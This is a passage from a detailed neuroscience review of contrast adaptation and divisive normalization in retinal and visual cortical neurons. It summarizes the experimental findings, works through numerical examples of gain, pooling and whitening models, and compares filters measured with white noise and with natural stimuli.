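Over the next half-minute the threshold rose further, but the filter kept its shape. On a scale where identical filters score 0, the filters before and just after the switch differed by 0.82 in the salamander and 0.89 in the rabbit. The filters from early and late in the high-contrast period differed by only 0.11 and 0.13, about as much as two independent measurements from the same late period. The experimenters also played the same three-second flicker sequence at those two times. The cells fired at the same moments in the sequence, but with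 fewer spikes at each moment late in the period.

An experimenter who wants only the time course of a ganglion cell's filter can therefore start collecting data soon after a switch, without waiting for the gain and threshold to settle.

Kim and Rieke added the same test stimulus, a 50-millisecond dimming, every two seconds to noise with a contrast of 8% or 24%. They measured the current flowing into the ganglion cell rather than its spikes. During the high-contrast noise, the response to the dimming was smaller and peaked sooner. This alone doesn't prove that the cell had adapted, because the noise was still present, and a fixed curve that saturates could also have reduced the average response.

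A second test avoids this problem. Kim and Rieke showed ten seconds of flickering noise at 21% contrast, then a dimming against a steady background. Shortly after the noise ended, the response to the dimming was about half its normal size, and it took two to three seconds to recover. The filter covers only about the last 0.2 seconds of the stimulus, so a linear-nonlinear model with fixed parameters cannot explain an effect that lasts this long after the noise.

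To follow the time course more closely, they switched between 8% and 21% contrast every 20 seconds and tracked the size of the current fluctuations. After a rise in contrast, the fluctuations in one cell shrank with two time constants, 0.6 seconds and 11 seconds. Across cells, the faster component was about twice as large as the slower one. After a fall in contrast, the change had a single time constant, which ranged from 4 to 18 seconds. Depending on the study, "fast adaptation" can mean a change within a tenth of a second or one that takes about a second.

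Cells may adjust more slowly to a fall in contrast than to a rise because a fall takes more frames to detect. In Baccus and Meister's low-contrast noise, a frame that differs from the mean by 0.35 would be seven standard deviations out, so a single such frame is almost proof that contrast has risen. After a fall, a typical frame is within 0.05 of the mean, but so are 11% of high-contrast frames, so one frame is weaker evidence. Three such frames in a row, lasting 90 milliseconds in total, would occur only 0.15% of the time at high contrast. The statistics can therefore explain why adjustment is slower after a fall, but not why it takes seconds.

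### Cellular causes

Signals in the retina pass from photoreceptors to bipolar cells and then to ganglion cells, while horizontal and amacrine cells carry them sideways. Baccus and Meister recorded from all these cell types in the salamander. The photoreceptors and horizontal cells responded the same way at both contrasts. Some bipolar cells, 8 of 26 amacrine cells and all the ganglion cells adapted. Rieke (2001) traced the earliest adaptation to the dendrites of the bipolar cells, the branches that receive their input.

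The slow change in ganglion cells seems to be mostly a shift in voltage. When contrast rose, the average voltage inside a cell jumped toward the firing threshold, then drifted back by about 1 millivolt as the firing rate fell. To test whether the drift could cause the fall, Baccus and Meister injected a steady current that lowered the voltage by several millivolts, without changing the contrast. The cell fired about 20% fewer spikes, at nearly the same moments as before. The filter did not change, and the curve moved to the right, just as in slow adaptation. The injected shift was larger than the natural one, so the test shows that a voltage shift can produce this pattern, but only roughly how much of the natural effect it explains.

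Some of the bipolar cells that adapted slowly shifted in voltage and others changed the slope of their curve, but no cell clearly did both.

Ganglion cells also adapt when they convert current into spikes. Kim and Rieke injected randomly fluctuating current directly into a cell, bypassing the rest of the retina. When they raised the variance of the current from 225 to 625 square picoamperes, roughly the change that the two light contrasts had caused, the peak of the filter from current to spikes fell to 0.82 of its previous height. They combined this with the adaptation in the incoming current and predicted that the peak of the filter from light to spikes would fall to 0.55 of its previous height. The measured value was 0.52, so adaptation in the incoming current and in spike generation together account for nearly all of the change in that cell.

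Sodium channels, which open to start each spike, probably cause this last step. Blocking them with the poison tetrodotoxin removed most of the effect, whereas blocking calcium and potassium channels made little difference. Kim and Rieke suggest that large fluctuations in current leave more sodium channels temporarily inactive, which raises the threshold for a spike. Neurons in the visual cortex also adapt to contrast through their own membrane properties, but potassium channels appear to cause most of that adaptation.

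Whether the fast change counts as adaptation still depends on the model. Baccus and Meister point out that in Victor's 1987 model, a feedback loop adjusts the response to contrast, and no parameter changes when the contrast switches.

### How much of the change in contrast the gain cancels

If gain were inversely proportional to contrast, the filtered and scaled stimulus would always cover the same range. Real cells often fall short of this. Suppose a cell's gain, in arbitrary units, is

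gain = 1 / (0.1 + contrast)

which is a simple case of divisive normalization. At a contrast of 0.1 the gain is 5, and at 0.4 it is 2, or 40% of its former value. Contrast has risen fourfold, so full compensation would require the gain to fall to 25%. The output range, which is proportional to gain times contrast, goes from 0.5 to 0.8. It grows 1.6-fold, where a cell with a fixed gain would have a fourfold increase.

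How fully gain compensates for a change in contrast depends on the contrast range. If contrast rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the same cell's gain falls only to 79% of its value at 0.01, and its output range grows 3.1-fold. An experimenter who tested only low contrasts might conclude that the cell hardly adapts.

When the stimulus contrast rose 2.6-fold, the peak of the filter from light to spikes in Kim and Rieke's cell fell to 0.52 of its value at the lower contrast. Judging by the peak alone, the output range grew about 1.4-fold (2.6 × 0.52).

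Some neurons seem to compensate fully. In *Shifts in Coding Properties and Maintenance of Information Transmission during Adaptation*, Maravall, Petersen and colleagues (2007) studied the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, in anaesthetized rats. They moved the whiskers with Gaussian noise and switched its standard deviation every five seconds between two values, the lower 0.7 times the higher. Most neurons responded to the speed of a movement regardless of its direction, so their spike-triggered averages were nearly blank and the experimenters used spike-triggered covariance instead.

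They fully analysed ten single neurons, using only the last three seconds of each block. In nine of them, the firing rate adapted over a few hundred milliseconds after each switch. The two curves for each of these neurons differed when plotted against the actual movement, but coincided when plotted against the movement divided by its standard deviation. In 2000, Brenner and colleagues had found the same kind of rescaling in the fly neuron H1.

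Rescaling also preserved the information that each spike carried about the stimulus. In the adapting neurons, a spike carried about as much information about the main stimulus feature at low variance as at high variance (a ratio of 1.05). The tenth neuron did not adapt, its curve did not fully rescale, and its spikes carried only 0.53 times as much information at low variance as at high variance. This fits the idea that rescaling maintains the information, but it is only one neuron, and Maravall and colleagues suspect it may have been an incoming fibre from the thalamus.

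The small step in standard deviation makes it hard to tell full compensation from partial. For a 1.4-fold rise, full compensation would cut the gain to 70% of its original value. In the cell described by the formula above, a rise in contrast from 0.28 to 0.4 would cut it to 76%. The measured curve has to be quite precise to distinguish the two, while a fourfold step would separate them easily. Maravall and colleagues also simulated a neuron with fixed filters and found no rescaling, though other fixed models can mimic a change in gain.

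### Which statistic sets the gain

Calling this contrast adaptation assumes that the gain depends on the standard deviation. This is hard to check with Gaussian noise, because many other measures of spread rise in proportion to it. In the whisker experiment, for instance, the average speed rose with the standard deviation, so the neurons might have adapted to either.

In *The Statistical Computation Underlying Contrast Gain Control*, Bonin, Mante and Carandini (2006) used non-Gaussian noise to separate the possibilities. They recorded from 25 cells in the cat's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. The stimuli were grids of squares in five shades of grey. By changing how often each shade appeared, they could vary the skewness (whether the extreme values are mostly dark or mostly light) or the kurtosis (how common extreme values are) without changing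 the mean or noticeably changing the standard deviation.

Bonin and colleagues estimated the filters with the spike-triggered average, which can be biased with noise of this kind. Some filters changed height when only the skewness changed. For OFF cells, which respond to darkening, skewing the noise towards light shades reduced the filter's height by 12%. To test whether bias caused these changes, they simulated each cell with a fixed filter and a fixed curve and analysed the simulated spikes in the same way. The simulated filters changed by similar amounts, so the bias explained the effect. After correction for this bias, changes in skewness or kurtosis left the typical gain within 5% of its control value.

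The standard deviation had a much larger effect. When it rose 2.1-fold, from its lowest to its highest value, the gain of ON cells, which respond to brightening, fell by a factor of 2.13, which is full compensation within measurement error. For OFF cells the factor was 1.63, so their output range grew by about 30%. In the salamander, OFF cells adapt more than ON cells. Kim and Rieke found that contrast affected the input currents of OFF cells two to three times as much as those of ON cells, and Chander and Chichilnisky saw a similar asymmetry in the spikes.

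Bonin and colleagues also argue that the gain doesn't follow the average absolute deviation from the mean, a measure of spread that is simpler to compute because it requires no squaring. Changing the kurtosis moved this average from 19.2 to either 21.1 or 17.3 candelas per square metre, but left the standard deviation almost the same. A gain inversely proportional to the average absolute deviation would have fallen by 9% or risen by 11%. The measured gains were 1 or 2% above the control value in both cases, with errors of about 3%.

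Tkačik, Ghosh and colleagues (2012), in *Retinal adaptation and invariance to changes in higher-order stimulus statistics*, tested a much wider range of skewness and kurtosis, taken from photographs of natural scenes. They showed salamander retinas a uniform flickering field and estimated the filters with maximally informative dimensions. For 19 of 23 cells, stretching the horizontal axis by the ratio of the contrasts and the vertical axis by the ratio of the average firing rates lined up the curves at contrasts of about 0.10 and 0.18. The need for the vertical stretch shows that the cells had not compensated perfectly.

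Skewness and kurtosis had almost no effect on the filters or the curves. In a second experiment with 40 cells, predictions from a model fitted separately to each of seven non-Gaussian stimulus sets correlated 0.74 with the measured firing rates. A single model fitted to all seven sets did nearly as well, at 0.72. The plain spike-triggered average, however, changed shape with the skewness because of its bias.

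Tkačik and colleagues explain why cells may not need to adapt to these statistics. A filter adds up many frames, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian even if the individual values are not. If a filter weights nine independent frames equally, a skewness of 1.9 in the frames becomes 0.63 in the sum, and an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3) of 5.3 becomes 0.6. A twofold difference in standard deviation, however, remains twofold after filtering. In their simulations, a model cell without adaptation transmitted much less information when contrast fell, but lost none when skewness changed.

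This explanation also limits what the two experiments can show. In both, each frame was independent of the one before. In a natural scene, neighbouring points and successive moments are correlated, so skewness could remain after filtering and affect the gain. The results also rule out only a mechanism that averages the absolute deviations of individual pixels. A mechanism that does so after filtering remains possible, because the filtered signal would be nearly Gaussian, and its average absolute deviation would be about 0.8 times its standard deviation whatever the kurtosis of the pixels.

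### High contrast in part of the receptive field

In a natural scene, half of a receptive field may lie on foliage and the other half on plain sky. Adaptation of the cell as a whole changes only the amplitude of its filter, but if each part adapts separately, the filter's spatial shape also changes.

Suppose a cell weights two regions equally and follows the formula above, and the contrast is 0.4 in one region and 0.1 in the other. If each region has its own gain, the gains are 2 and 5, and the measured filter is two and a half times as tall in the low-contrast region. If the regions share a gain based on their combined root-mean-square contrast of 0.29, that gain is about 2.6 and the filter is equally tall in both. Someone who compared the uneven filter with one measured using noise of uniform contrast might think the cell's connections had changed.

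Earlier evidence was mixed on whether contrast adaptation is global, acting across the whole receptive field, or local to parts of it. Shapley and Victor found that adaptation in the cat did not depend on where in the receptive field the bars of a grating fell, which suggests a shared gain. Brown and Masland (2001) saw bursts of firing in rabbit ganglion cells when a small patch of stimulation moved to a new place, and interpreted this as local adaptation. Garvert and Gollisch (2013) found mostly global adaptation in the salamander.

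Khani and Gollisch (2017), in *Diversity in spatial scope of contrast adaptation among mouse retinal ganglion cells*, tested 398 mouse retinal ganglion cells. They divided the screen into two interleaved sets of small squares, so that most receptive fields included squares from both. The contrast of one set switched between 20% and 100% every 40 seconds, while the other stayed at 20%. They estimated a separate temporal filter for each set.

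Some cells adapted locally. When the contrast rose, their filter peaked 23 milliseconds sooner in the squares where it had risen but only 6 milliseconds sooner in the others. In globally adapting cells, the shifts were 18 and 17 milliseconds. A third group hardly changed its filters anywhere. A fourth changed them more in the squares where contrast had stayed the same, mainly through a larger second peak of opposite sign. These groups are the extremes of a continuous distribution, and Khani and Gollisch don't present them as separate cell types. But all seven cells that they could identify as transient OFF-alpha cells adapted globally, so the spatial extent of adaptation probably depends on cell type.

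Changes in sensitivity were less local than changes in speed. In most cells, including many whose filters hardly changed, raising the contrast in one set of squares lowered the sensitivity in both sets. Only the locally adapting cells showed a clearly larger drop where the contrast had risen. Changes in gain and timing can therefore have different spatial extents in the same cell. Measuring both extents requires a stimulus whose contrast varies within the receptive field, but most contrast-switching experiments use uniform flicker.

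### The loss of absolute contrast

Adaptation lets a neuron use its limited range of firing rates at every contrast, but it makes the size of a stimulus change harder to recover from the response. If the gain compensates fully, the response depends only on the size of the filtered stimulus relative to its recent standard deviation. A departure of 0.1 from the mean in noise with a contrast of 0.1 produces the same response as a departure of 0.4 in noise with a contrast of 0.4. The response alone does not reveal whether the light changed a little in fog or a lot in sunshine. Tkačik and colleagues point out that anything that decodes the spikes therefore needs some knowledge of the context.

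Partial compensation preserves some of this information. In the worked example, the output range at high contrast is 1.6 times the range at low contrast, so the size of the fluctuations in firing still indicates the contrast, though less clearly than in a cell that does not adapt.

Fairhall and colleagues addressed this ambiguity in 2001 by varying the spread of velocities over time and recording from the fly's H1 neuron. They found that after the spread changes, the relation between individual spikes and velocity rescales quickly, while the firing rate keeps changing slowly. They concluded that the timing of individual spikes carries information about velocity relative to its current spread, and that the overall rate and the pattern of intervals between spikes carry information about the spread.

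Baccus and Meister note the similarity to the retina, where the filter changes immediately but the number of spikes drifts for many seconds. The whisker experiment is consistent with this. Maravall and colleagues divided each curve by the neuron's average firing rate before comparing them, and that rate was markedly higher in the high-variance periods. The rescaled curves therefore coincide even though the rate still distinguishes the two conditions.

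The firing rate is an imperfect measure of contrast because it also depends on how long ago the contrast changed. In the salamander retina, the rate falls gradually during high contrast and recovers gradually during low contrast, so the same contrast produces a range of rates. Cells that adapt weakly could help resolve this ambiguity. Khani and Gollisch found that some mouse ganglion cells had filters that barely changed with contrast. The sensitivity of these cells also changed less than that of other cells, so fluctuations in their firing should follow absolute contrast more closely.

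## Modelling divisive normalization and its effect on the filter

The worked examples above used a cell whose gain is 1/(0.1 + contrast), but they did not explain how the cell gets a measure of contrast. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that V1 neurons inhibit one another, so that the activity of the whole group serves as the measure. The standard models of the time had no such inhibition and did not fully explain the recorded responses.

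### Heeger's equation

In its usual form, the model gives the response of neuron j as

R_j = γ D_j^n / (σ^n + Σ_k α_jk D_k^n)

The drive D_j is neuron j's filtered stimulus with negative values set to zero. The exponent n makes strong drives count for more than weak ones, and averages about 2 in V1. The sum runs over the pool, a large group of neurons that prefer various orientations and nearby positions. The pool weight α_jk sets how much neuron k contributes to neuron j's divisor. The constant σ keeps the divisor above zero and determines how strong the drive must be before the response levels off. The constant γ sets the maximum response.

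Suppose n is 2, σ is 0.2, γ is 50 spikes per second, and both the pool's sum and the neuron's squared drive equal the squared contrast of a grating. At contrasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the neuron fires at 10, 25, 40 and 47 spikes per second, so the response saturates. Suppose rotating the grating then cuts the squared drive to a fifth, while the pool stays the same because it includes neurons of every orientation. The rates become 2, 5, 8 and 9 spikes per second, which saturate at the same contrasts.

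If the neuron instead had a fixed saturating curve f, with only its own drive in the divisor, the rotated grating would produce 38 spikes per second at a contrast of 0.8. Real V1 neurons saturate at about the same contrast for every orientation, however low the firing rate, which supports a divisor that pools the drive of many neurons.

The equation also explains why a stimulus that has no effect alone can suppress the response to another. A second grating, at right angles to the first and with a contrast of 0.4, gives this neuron no drive but adds 0.16 to the divisor. When the first grating has a contrast of 0.2, adding the second reduces the response from 25 to 8 spikes per second. At a contrast of 0.8, the response falls only from 47 to 38, because the first grating then contributes most of the divisor.

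A stimulus can even excite a neuron when shown alone and suppress it when shown with another. For a neuron with the response

R = (c1 + 0.2 c2) / (0.1 + c1 + c2)

the second stimulus alone, at a contrast of 0.3, gives 0.15. The first alone, at 0.5, gives 0.83, and both together give 0.62. An experimenter who showed the stimuli one at a time would assign the second a positive weight, and one who added it to the first would assign it a negative weight.

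### When the filter changes size and when it changes shape

If every input has the same divisor and that divisor stays constant within a stimulus set, division only scales the measured filter. Otherwise, it can change the filter's shape.

Suppose a model cell adds two channels, each with an underlying weight of 1, after dividing each channel by 1 plus the root-mean-square of its own input, much as in the locally adapting ganglion cells of the mouse. With root-mean-square inputs of 1 and 1, the measured weights are both 0.5. With inputs of 4 and 1, they are 0.2 and 0.5. If both channels are instead divided by 1 plus the root-mean-square of their pooled input, as in the globally adapting cells, inputs of 4 and 1 give a pooled value of 2.9, and both measured weights are 0.26.

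These divisors average the input over the whole set. Heeger's equation instead uses the current stimulus, so the divisor fluctuates from moment to moment. For independent Gaussian inputs, linear regression gives the following weights:

| What the model divides by | Inputs of 1 and 1 | Inputs of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + average size of the channel's own input | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| 1 + current size of the channel's own input | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.16, 0.41 |
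| 1 + average size of the shared pool | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| 1 + current size of the shared pool | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.32 |

Separate divisors change the filter's shape in nearly the same way whether they depend on the average input or the current input. The measured filters are therefore weak evidence about whether the cell has adapted to the recent past or applies a fixed rule to the present stimulus.

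The last row shows that sharing a pool doesn't always preserve the filter's shape. The first channel supplies most of the pool, so its largest values coincide with the strongest division, and its weight comes out lower. In a pool of hundreds of independent channels, no channel would have much influence on the divisor, and the result would be close to the result in the row above. With white noise, which has the same variance in every channel, a pool that weights all channels equally preserves the shape even if it has only two channels.

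### Recovering the suppressive filters from spikes

Experimenters seldom know in advance what a neuron's pool contains. Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli, in *Characterizing Neural Gain Control using Spike-triggered Covariance*, developed a way to estimate it. In their model, one excitatory filter k drives the cell and several suppressive filters k_i divide its response:

rate = (k·s)² / (σ² + Σ w_i (k_i·s)²) when k·s is positive, and zero otherwise

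They first estimate the excitatory filter with the spike-triggered average. They then remove the part of each stimulus that lies along this filter and apply spike-triggered covariance to the rest, to look for directions in which the variance before spikes is unusually low.

In a simulation with five suppressive filters and about 37,000 spikes, five directions had clearly reduced variance, and they spanned nearly the same space as the true filters. The method found four suppressive directions in a salamander ganglion cell and two in a macaque ganglion cell. These directions are only axes for the space of suppressive stimuli, and each need not correspond to a real neuron in the pool.

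The macaque result is based on 36,430 spikes, and the salamander result on 623 spikes and a window of 60 frames. The salamander stimulus was also binary noise, which produced spurious suppressive filters in the simulation described earlier. Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli reduced this risk by discarding directions in which the stimuli varied little and equalizing the variance in the others, but the number of suppressive filters in the salamander cell is still uncertain.

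The first step assumes that each suppressive filter is either perpendicular to the excitatory filter or identical to it. If a suppressive filter overlaps the excitatory one only partly, the spike-triggered average is biased. For example, let the excitatory filter respond to x alone and the suppressive filter to x + y:

rate = x² / (1 + (x + y)²) for positive x

The stimuli (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the cell the same drive, but its rates are 0.2 and 1. Averaging the two stimuli in proportion to these rates gives weights of 1 for x and −0.67 for y. At a tenth of the amplitude, the constant 1 dominates the divisor, and the weights are 1 and −0.02. So a cell with one fixed excitatory filter has measured filters that differ in both shape and height between high and low contrast.

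In the salamander cell, the spike-triggered average was slower at a contrast of 8.5% than at 34%. Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli fitted one model to the data from both contrasts, with a single excitatory filter and suppressive filters free to overlap it. The spike-triggered average of spikes simulated from this model changed with contrast in a similar way. The faster filters that Baccus and Meister measured within 0.2 seconds of a rise in contrast could therefore come from division by the current stimulus, with no change in the excitatory filter. The simulation is evidence that this explanation can work, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because the model was fitted to the same two contrasts it reproduced.

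Pool weights can also be derived from theory. *Modeling and Characterization of Neural Gain Control* (Schwartz, 2002) started from efficient coding, the hypothesis that neurons carry as much information about their inputs as their limited resources allow. Schwartz optimized the parameters of a normalization model for a collection of natural images or sounds, and the model then reproduced some nonlinear properties of typical neurons in V1 and the auditory nerve. This helps explain why a neuron has the pool it has, but it does not determine the pool of any particular neuron.

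### Broad and feature-specific pools

The make-up of the pool matters much more for photographs than for noise. Iyer and Burge, in *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, simulated V1 filters on 30,888 patches from 99 photographs and compared two divisors. Broadband normalization divides by all the contrast in the patch. Feature-specific normalization, which they call narrowband, divides mainly by the contrast at the orientations and spatial frequencies that the filter passes:

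N_broad = √(Σ c²)

N_narrow = Σ A_c A_f

Here c is the contrast at each pixel, and A_c and A_f are the amplitudes of the patch and the filter at each frequency and orientation.

With broadband normalization, the responses to photographs followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Most patches hardly drove the filter and a few drove it strongly. With feature-specific normalization, the distribution was close to Gaussian and its standard deviation was about two and a half times as large. For white noise, and for noise with the power spectrum of natural images, the responses were approximately Gaussian with either kind of normalization.

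This is because the share of a patch's contrast that falls within the filter's range varies greatly between photographs. Suppose two patches both have a total contrast of 1, with 0.5 of it in the filter's range in the first and 0.05 in the second. If the filtered stimulus is half of the contrast in range, it is 0.25 for the first patch and 0.025 for the second. Broadband normalization divides both by the total contrast, which leaves this tenfold difference, while feature-specific normalization divides each by its contrast in range and gives 0.5 for both. In white noise with many pixels, the share varies much less, so the two divisors are nearly proportional.

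A recording made only with noise may therefore contain almost no evidence about which pool the cell has. Models that sum several squared filter outputs usually leave out normalization, and they predict responses to noise well but responses to photographs poorly. Iyer and Burge suggest that this is partly because leaving out normalization makes little difference for noise but a larger one for photographs.

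The pool's area also matters. In their simulations, a pool covering more of the image than the filter did reduced the responses of filters for fine detail the most, because a larger area brings more of a photograph's coarse contrast into the divisor. A cell with such a pool would have a lower gain for photographs than for white noise with the same contrast within the filter's range, even if its excitatory filter did not change.

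These results come from model neurons, but they lead to a prediction about real ones. Rectifying and squaring a Gaussian drive produces firing rates with a chi-square distribution. Iyer and Burge found that recordings from cat visual cortex, published by Baddeley and colleagues in 1997, fit this prediction. Baddeley and colleagues had described the rates as exponential and related this to efficient coding. An exponential distribution is a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the recordings are consistent with both accounts.

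### Division by a running average

Even division by the current stimulus takes time if it depends on signals from other neurons. Heeger (1993) analyzed the dynamics of the normalization model and found that its cells fire a burst when a stimulus appears, before the pool's activity has built up. The burst is shorter at higher contrast. An experiment that uses very brief frames may therefore measure a cell that is only partly normalized.

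To model the memory explicitly, suppose the first channel in the two-channel example keeps a running average of its squared input, with a time constant of 10 seconds. When its input rises from 1 to 4, its weight falls from 0.5 towards 0.2, completing 88% of the change in 10 seconds. When the input drops back to 1, the weight recovers by only 27% in 10 seconds, because the earlier large squared values still dominate the average. Retinal cells also adjust more slowly to a fall in contrast than to a rise, and averaging squared inputs would produce this asymmetry without separate mechanisms for the two directions.

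The division can also depend on whether the past resembles the present. *Specificity and timescales of cortical adaptation as inferences about natural movie statistics* (2016) presents a Bayesian model with flexible normalization, based on what the model has learned from natural films. This reproduced how brief adaptation changes neurons' stimulus preferences. To reproduce classical contrast adaptation, the model also had to update its learned expectations during long exposure to new stimuli. In this account, brief and prolonged adaptation are different processes, and both affect the strength of normalization.

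### Pool weights that adapt

Orientation experiments contradict a model with a fixed pool and one adjustable gain, in which adaptation would scale all of a neuron's responses by the same factor. *Visual homeostatic processing in V1* (Nortmann, Rekauzke and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Benucci and colleagues showed gratings for 32 milliseconds each, with one orientation, the adaptor, appearing three to four times as often as the others. The neurons' responsiveness and selectivity both changed. Responses to the adaptor fell by just enough to keep the average activity constant across the population. Neurons that prefer nearby orientations also tend to shift their preference away from an adaptor.

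In 2016, Westrick, Heeger and Landy proposed that the pool weights adapt. In their model, each pair of neurons has a target for the product of its two responses. If the product exceeds the target, the weights between the two neurons rise and they suppress each other more.

Changes in normalization weights can move a neuron's preferred orientation without changing its drive. Suppose the adaptor is at 0 degrees, and a neuron's drive is 8, 10 and 8 at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. Before adaptation, the divisor is 1 at all three orientations. Adaptation then raises the weights from neurons tuned near the adaptor, and the divisors become 2, 1.5 and 1.1. The responses are now 4, 6.7 and 7.3, so the preferred orientation has moved from 20 to 30 degrees.

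Duong, Bredenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Coding Efficiency in Recurrent Cortical Circuits via Gain Control*, explain the same experiment without changing any connections. Their neurons excite one another through fixed weights W, and each has one adjustable gain g on its input f(s). The settled responses are

r = (I − W)⁻¹ (g ∘ f(s))

where I is the identity matrix and ∘ multiplies each neuron's input by its gain. Without W, changing a gain only rescales that neuron's responses. With W, it also changes the tuning of the neurons connected to it.

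If two neurons each receive half of the other's response, the first neuron's response is 1.33 times its own input plus 0.67 times the second neuron's input. If the gain on the first neuron's own input halves, both weights become 0.67. Its measured filter changes shape even though every connection stays the same.

The model sets its gains to minimize a combination of the error in reconstructing the stimulus, the total activity and the distance of the gains from their original values. It adjusts 255 gains, one for each neuron, whereas adapting a weight for every pair of neurons would mean adjusting about 65,000 weights. The model captured the main effects in recordings of 13 units from cat V1, including the shifts in preferred orientation. But the adapting-weights model can also account for these effects, so we can't tell from the recordings which of the two mechanisms the cortex uses.

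Experiments on pairs of stimuli give more direct evidence. Baker, Marinova and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal dynamics of normalization reweighting*, analysed brain-wave recordings from 100 people who viewed stimuli flickering at different rates. Suppression between the stimuli grew substantially during the first two to five seconds. Aschner, Solomon and colleagues, in *Temporal contingencies determine whether adaptation strengthens or weakens normalization*, found that adaptation can strengthen or weaken this suppression, depending on the relative timing of the adapting stimuli.

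Both results are consistent with pool weights that track which neurons are active together. A single gain per neuron cannot change the suppression between one pair of neurons without affecting other pairs. But brain waves combine the activity of many neurons, so the growing suppression may not reflect a change in the weights between individual cells.

### Whitening with fast gains and slow connections

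A population can also adapt to the correlations in its input. Whitening makes the responses uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. For the two pixels with a correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example, the whitening closest to the original input gives the first neuron weights of 1.49 on its own pixel and −0.75 on the neighbouring one. For uncorrelated pixels of the same variance, the weights are 1 and 0. A neuron that whitens its input therefore acquires a suppressive surround when the stimuli become correlated, which is a real change in its filter.

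*Adaptive whitening in neural populations with gain-modulating interneurons* (2023) introduced a circuit that does this with fixed connections. Interneurons, which relay signals within the circuit, receive weighted sums of the main neurons' responses, multiply them by adjustable gains and subtract the results from the main neurons' input. To whiten any input to 25 neurons, the circuit needs 325 interneurons, one for each variance and covariance.

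Duong, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive whitening with fast gain modulation and slow synaptic plasticity*, reduced this number by letting the connections learn slowly. The gains adapt to the current stimulus statistics, while the connections learn what many sets of statistics have in common. After each stimulus, the gain of interneuron i changes by

Δg_i = η (z_i² − ‖w_i‖²)

where z_i is the interneuron's input, w_i is its set of connection weights and η is the learning rate. The gain rises when the input varies more than it would if the responses were white, and settles when the two match.

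In the two-pixel example, one interneuron could receive the sum of the two responses and another their difference. If each interneuron's input weights are scaled to unit length, whitening requires gains of 0.34 and −0.55. When the correlation disappears, both gains return to zero and the surround vanishes, while the connections stay the same.

Duong, Simoncelli and colleagues trained the model on 5-by-5-pixel patches from 50 photographs, treating each photograph as a separate context. With only 25 interneurons, it approximately whitened patches from six new photographs, about as well as it did those from the training set. It did worse when they froze the gains, and much worse when they replaced the learned connections with random ones. The learned connections resembled striped patterns of different frequencies and orientations, which generally describe the correlations in photographs well.

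The model would explain how a neuron can quickly return to an earlier filter when the matching stimulus set reappears, because the connections retain their learned weights. But it allows gains and connection weights to take either sign, which is generally not possible in real neurons, and Duong, Simoncelli and colleagues did not test it on neural recordings. Responses in the cat recordings remain partly correlated after adaptation, and the recurrent model of Duong, Bredenberg and colleagues leaves similar correlations, so full whitening may be the wrong goal for V1.

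### Effects that normalization does not predict

The slow sideways shift of the response curve in salamander ganglion cells is closer to subtracting a constant from the drive than to dividing it. A divisor acting before the cell's threshold would instead stretch the curve, raising the threshold and lowering the slope in the same proportion.

Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli also found that, for some ganglion cells, the stimuli before spikes varied more than expected by chance along certain directions in stimulus space. Stimuli along these directions seem to make spikes more likely. A pool that only divides cannot produce this effect, so the model would need another excitatory filter.

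Fixed pool weights fail in V1 too, because suppression from outside a neuron's filter depends on the image. In Coen-Cagli, Kohn and Schwartz's 2015 model, the surround suppresses a neuron only when the surround and centre look similar. Fixed weights fitted to uniform gratings could therefore predict too much suppression for a photograph in which an object ends near the neuron's filter. The researchers still had to adjust the strength of suppression separately for each neuron in their model.

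Victor and colleagues found that the two matched sets of Hermite patterns gave filters of different shapes in more than half of the units they tested. A broadband pool would not predict this difference if the individual patterns have equal contrast energy, because it would divide the responses to all of them by the same amount. A pool with uneven weights might account for the difference. But with a free weight for every member of the pool, the equation could fit many patterns of responses, so a good fit to both sets would be weak evidence unless weights estimated from one set also predicted the responses to the other.

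## Comparing filters measured with noise and with natural stimuli

White noise and natural films differ in their power spectrum, in their higher-order structure and usually in how much contrast remains after a cell's filter is applied. If a cell has different filters for the two, any of these differences could be the reason. Efficient coding is useful here because it predicts how the filter should change at each frequency with the power spectrum alone.

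### What efficient coding predicts

In *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*, Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006) start with a cell whose filter L_A and curve f are the best possible combination for a Gaussian stimulus set A. They then derive the best filter for another Gaussian set, B, without specifying what "best" means.

Let P_A(k) be the amplitude of set A at spatial frequency k, which is the square root of its power. The filter multiplies this by L_A(k), its sensitivity at that frequency, so the filtered stimulus has amplitude L_A(k) P_A(k). For set B, the cell can keep exactly the same filtered amplitudes if its new filter satisfies

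L_A(k) P_A(k) = L_B(k) P_B(k)

at every frequency. The spectrum determines all the statistics of a Gaussian signal, so the filtered stimulus and the firing rate have the same statistics as before. By any measure based on those statistics, the cell does as well on B as it did on A. No other filter can do better on B, because the same equation would convert it into a filter that beat L_A on set A.

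In natural scenes, power falls roughly as 1/k², where k is spatial frequency, so amplitude falls roughly as 1/k. Suppose white noise has an amplitude of 1 at frequencies 1, 2, 4 and 8, and natural scenes have amplitudes of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 at those frequencies. A cell with a sensitivity of 1 at all four frequencies in noise should have sensitivities of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in natural scenes.

A retinal cell can become less sensitive to coarse patterns by strengthening its surround. If the centre's weights add up to 1 and the surround's to −0.2, brightening the whole field by one unit raises the filtered stimulus by 0.8. If the surround's weights add up to −0.8, the same brightening raises it by only 0.2. The response to fine stripes hardly changes, because light and dark stripes cancel within a broad surround however strong it is.

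An older, stricter version of efficient coding predicts whitening, which means that the filtered stimulus has the same amplitude at every frequency. The equation requires only that the filtered amplitude at each frequency be the same for both stimulus sets. For example, a cell with sensitivities of 1, 2, 2 and 1 at four frequencies in noise should have sensitivities of 0.25, 1, 2 and 2 in natural scenes. The filtered amplitudes are then 1, 2, 2 and 1 for both sets, which satisfies the equation but is not white.

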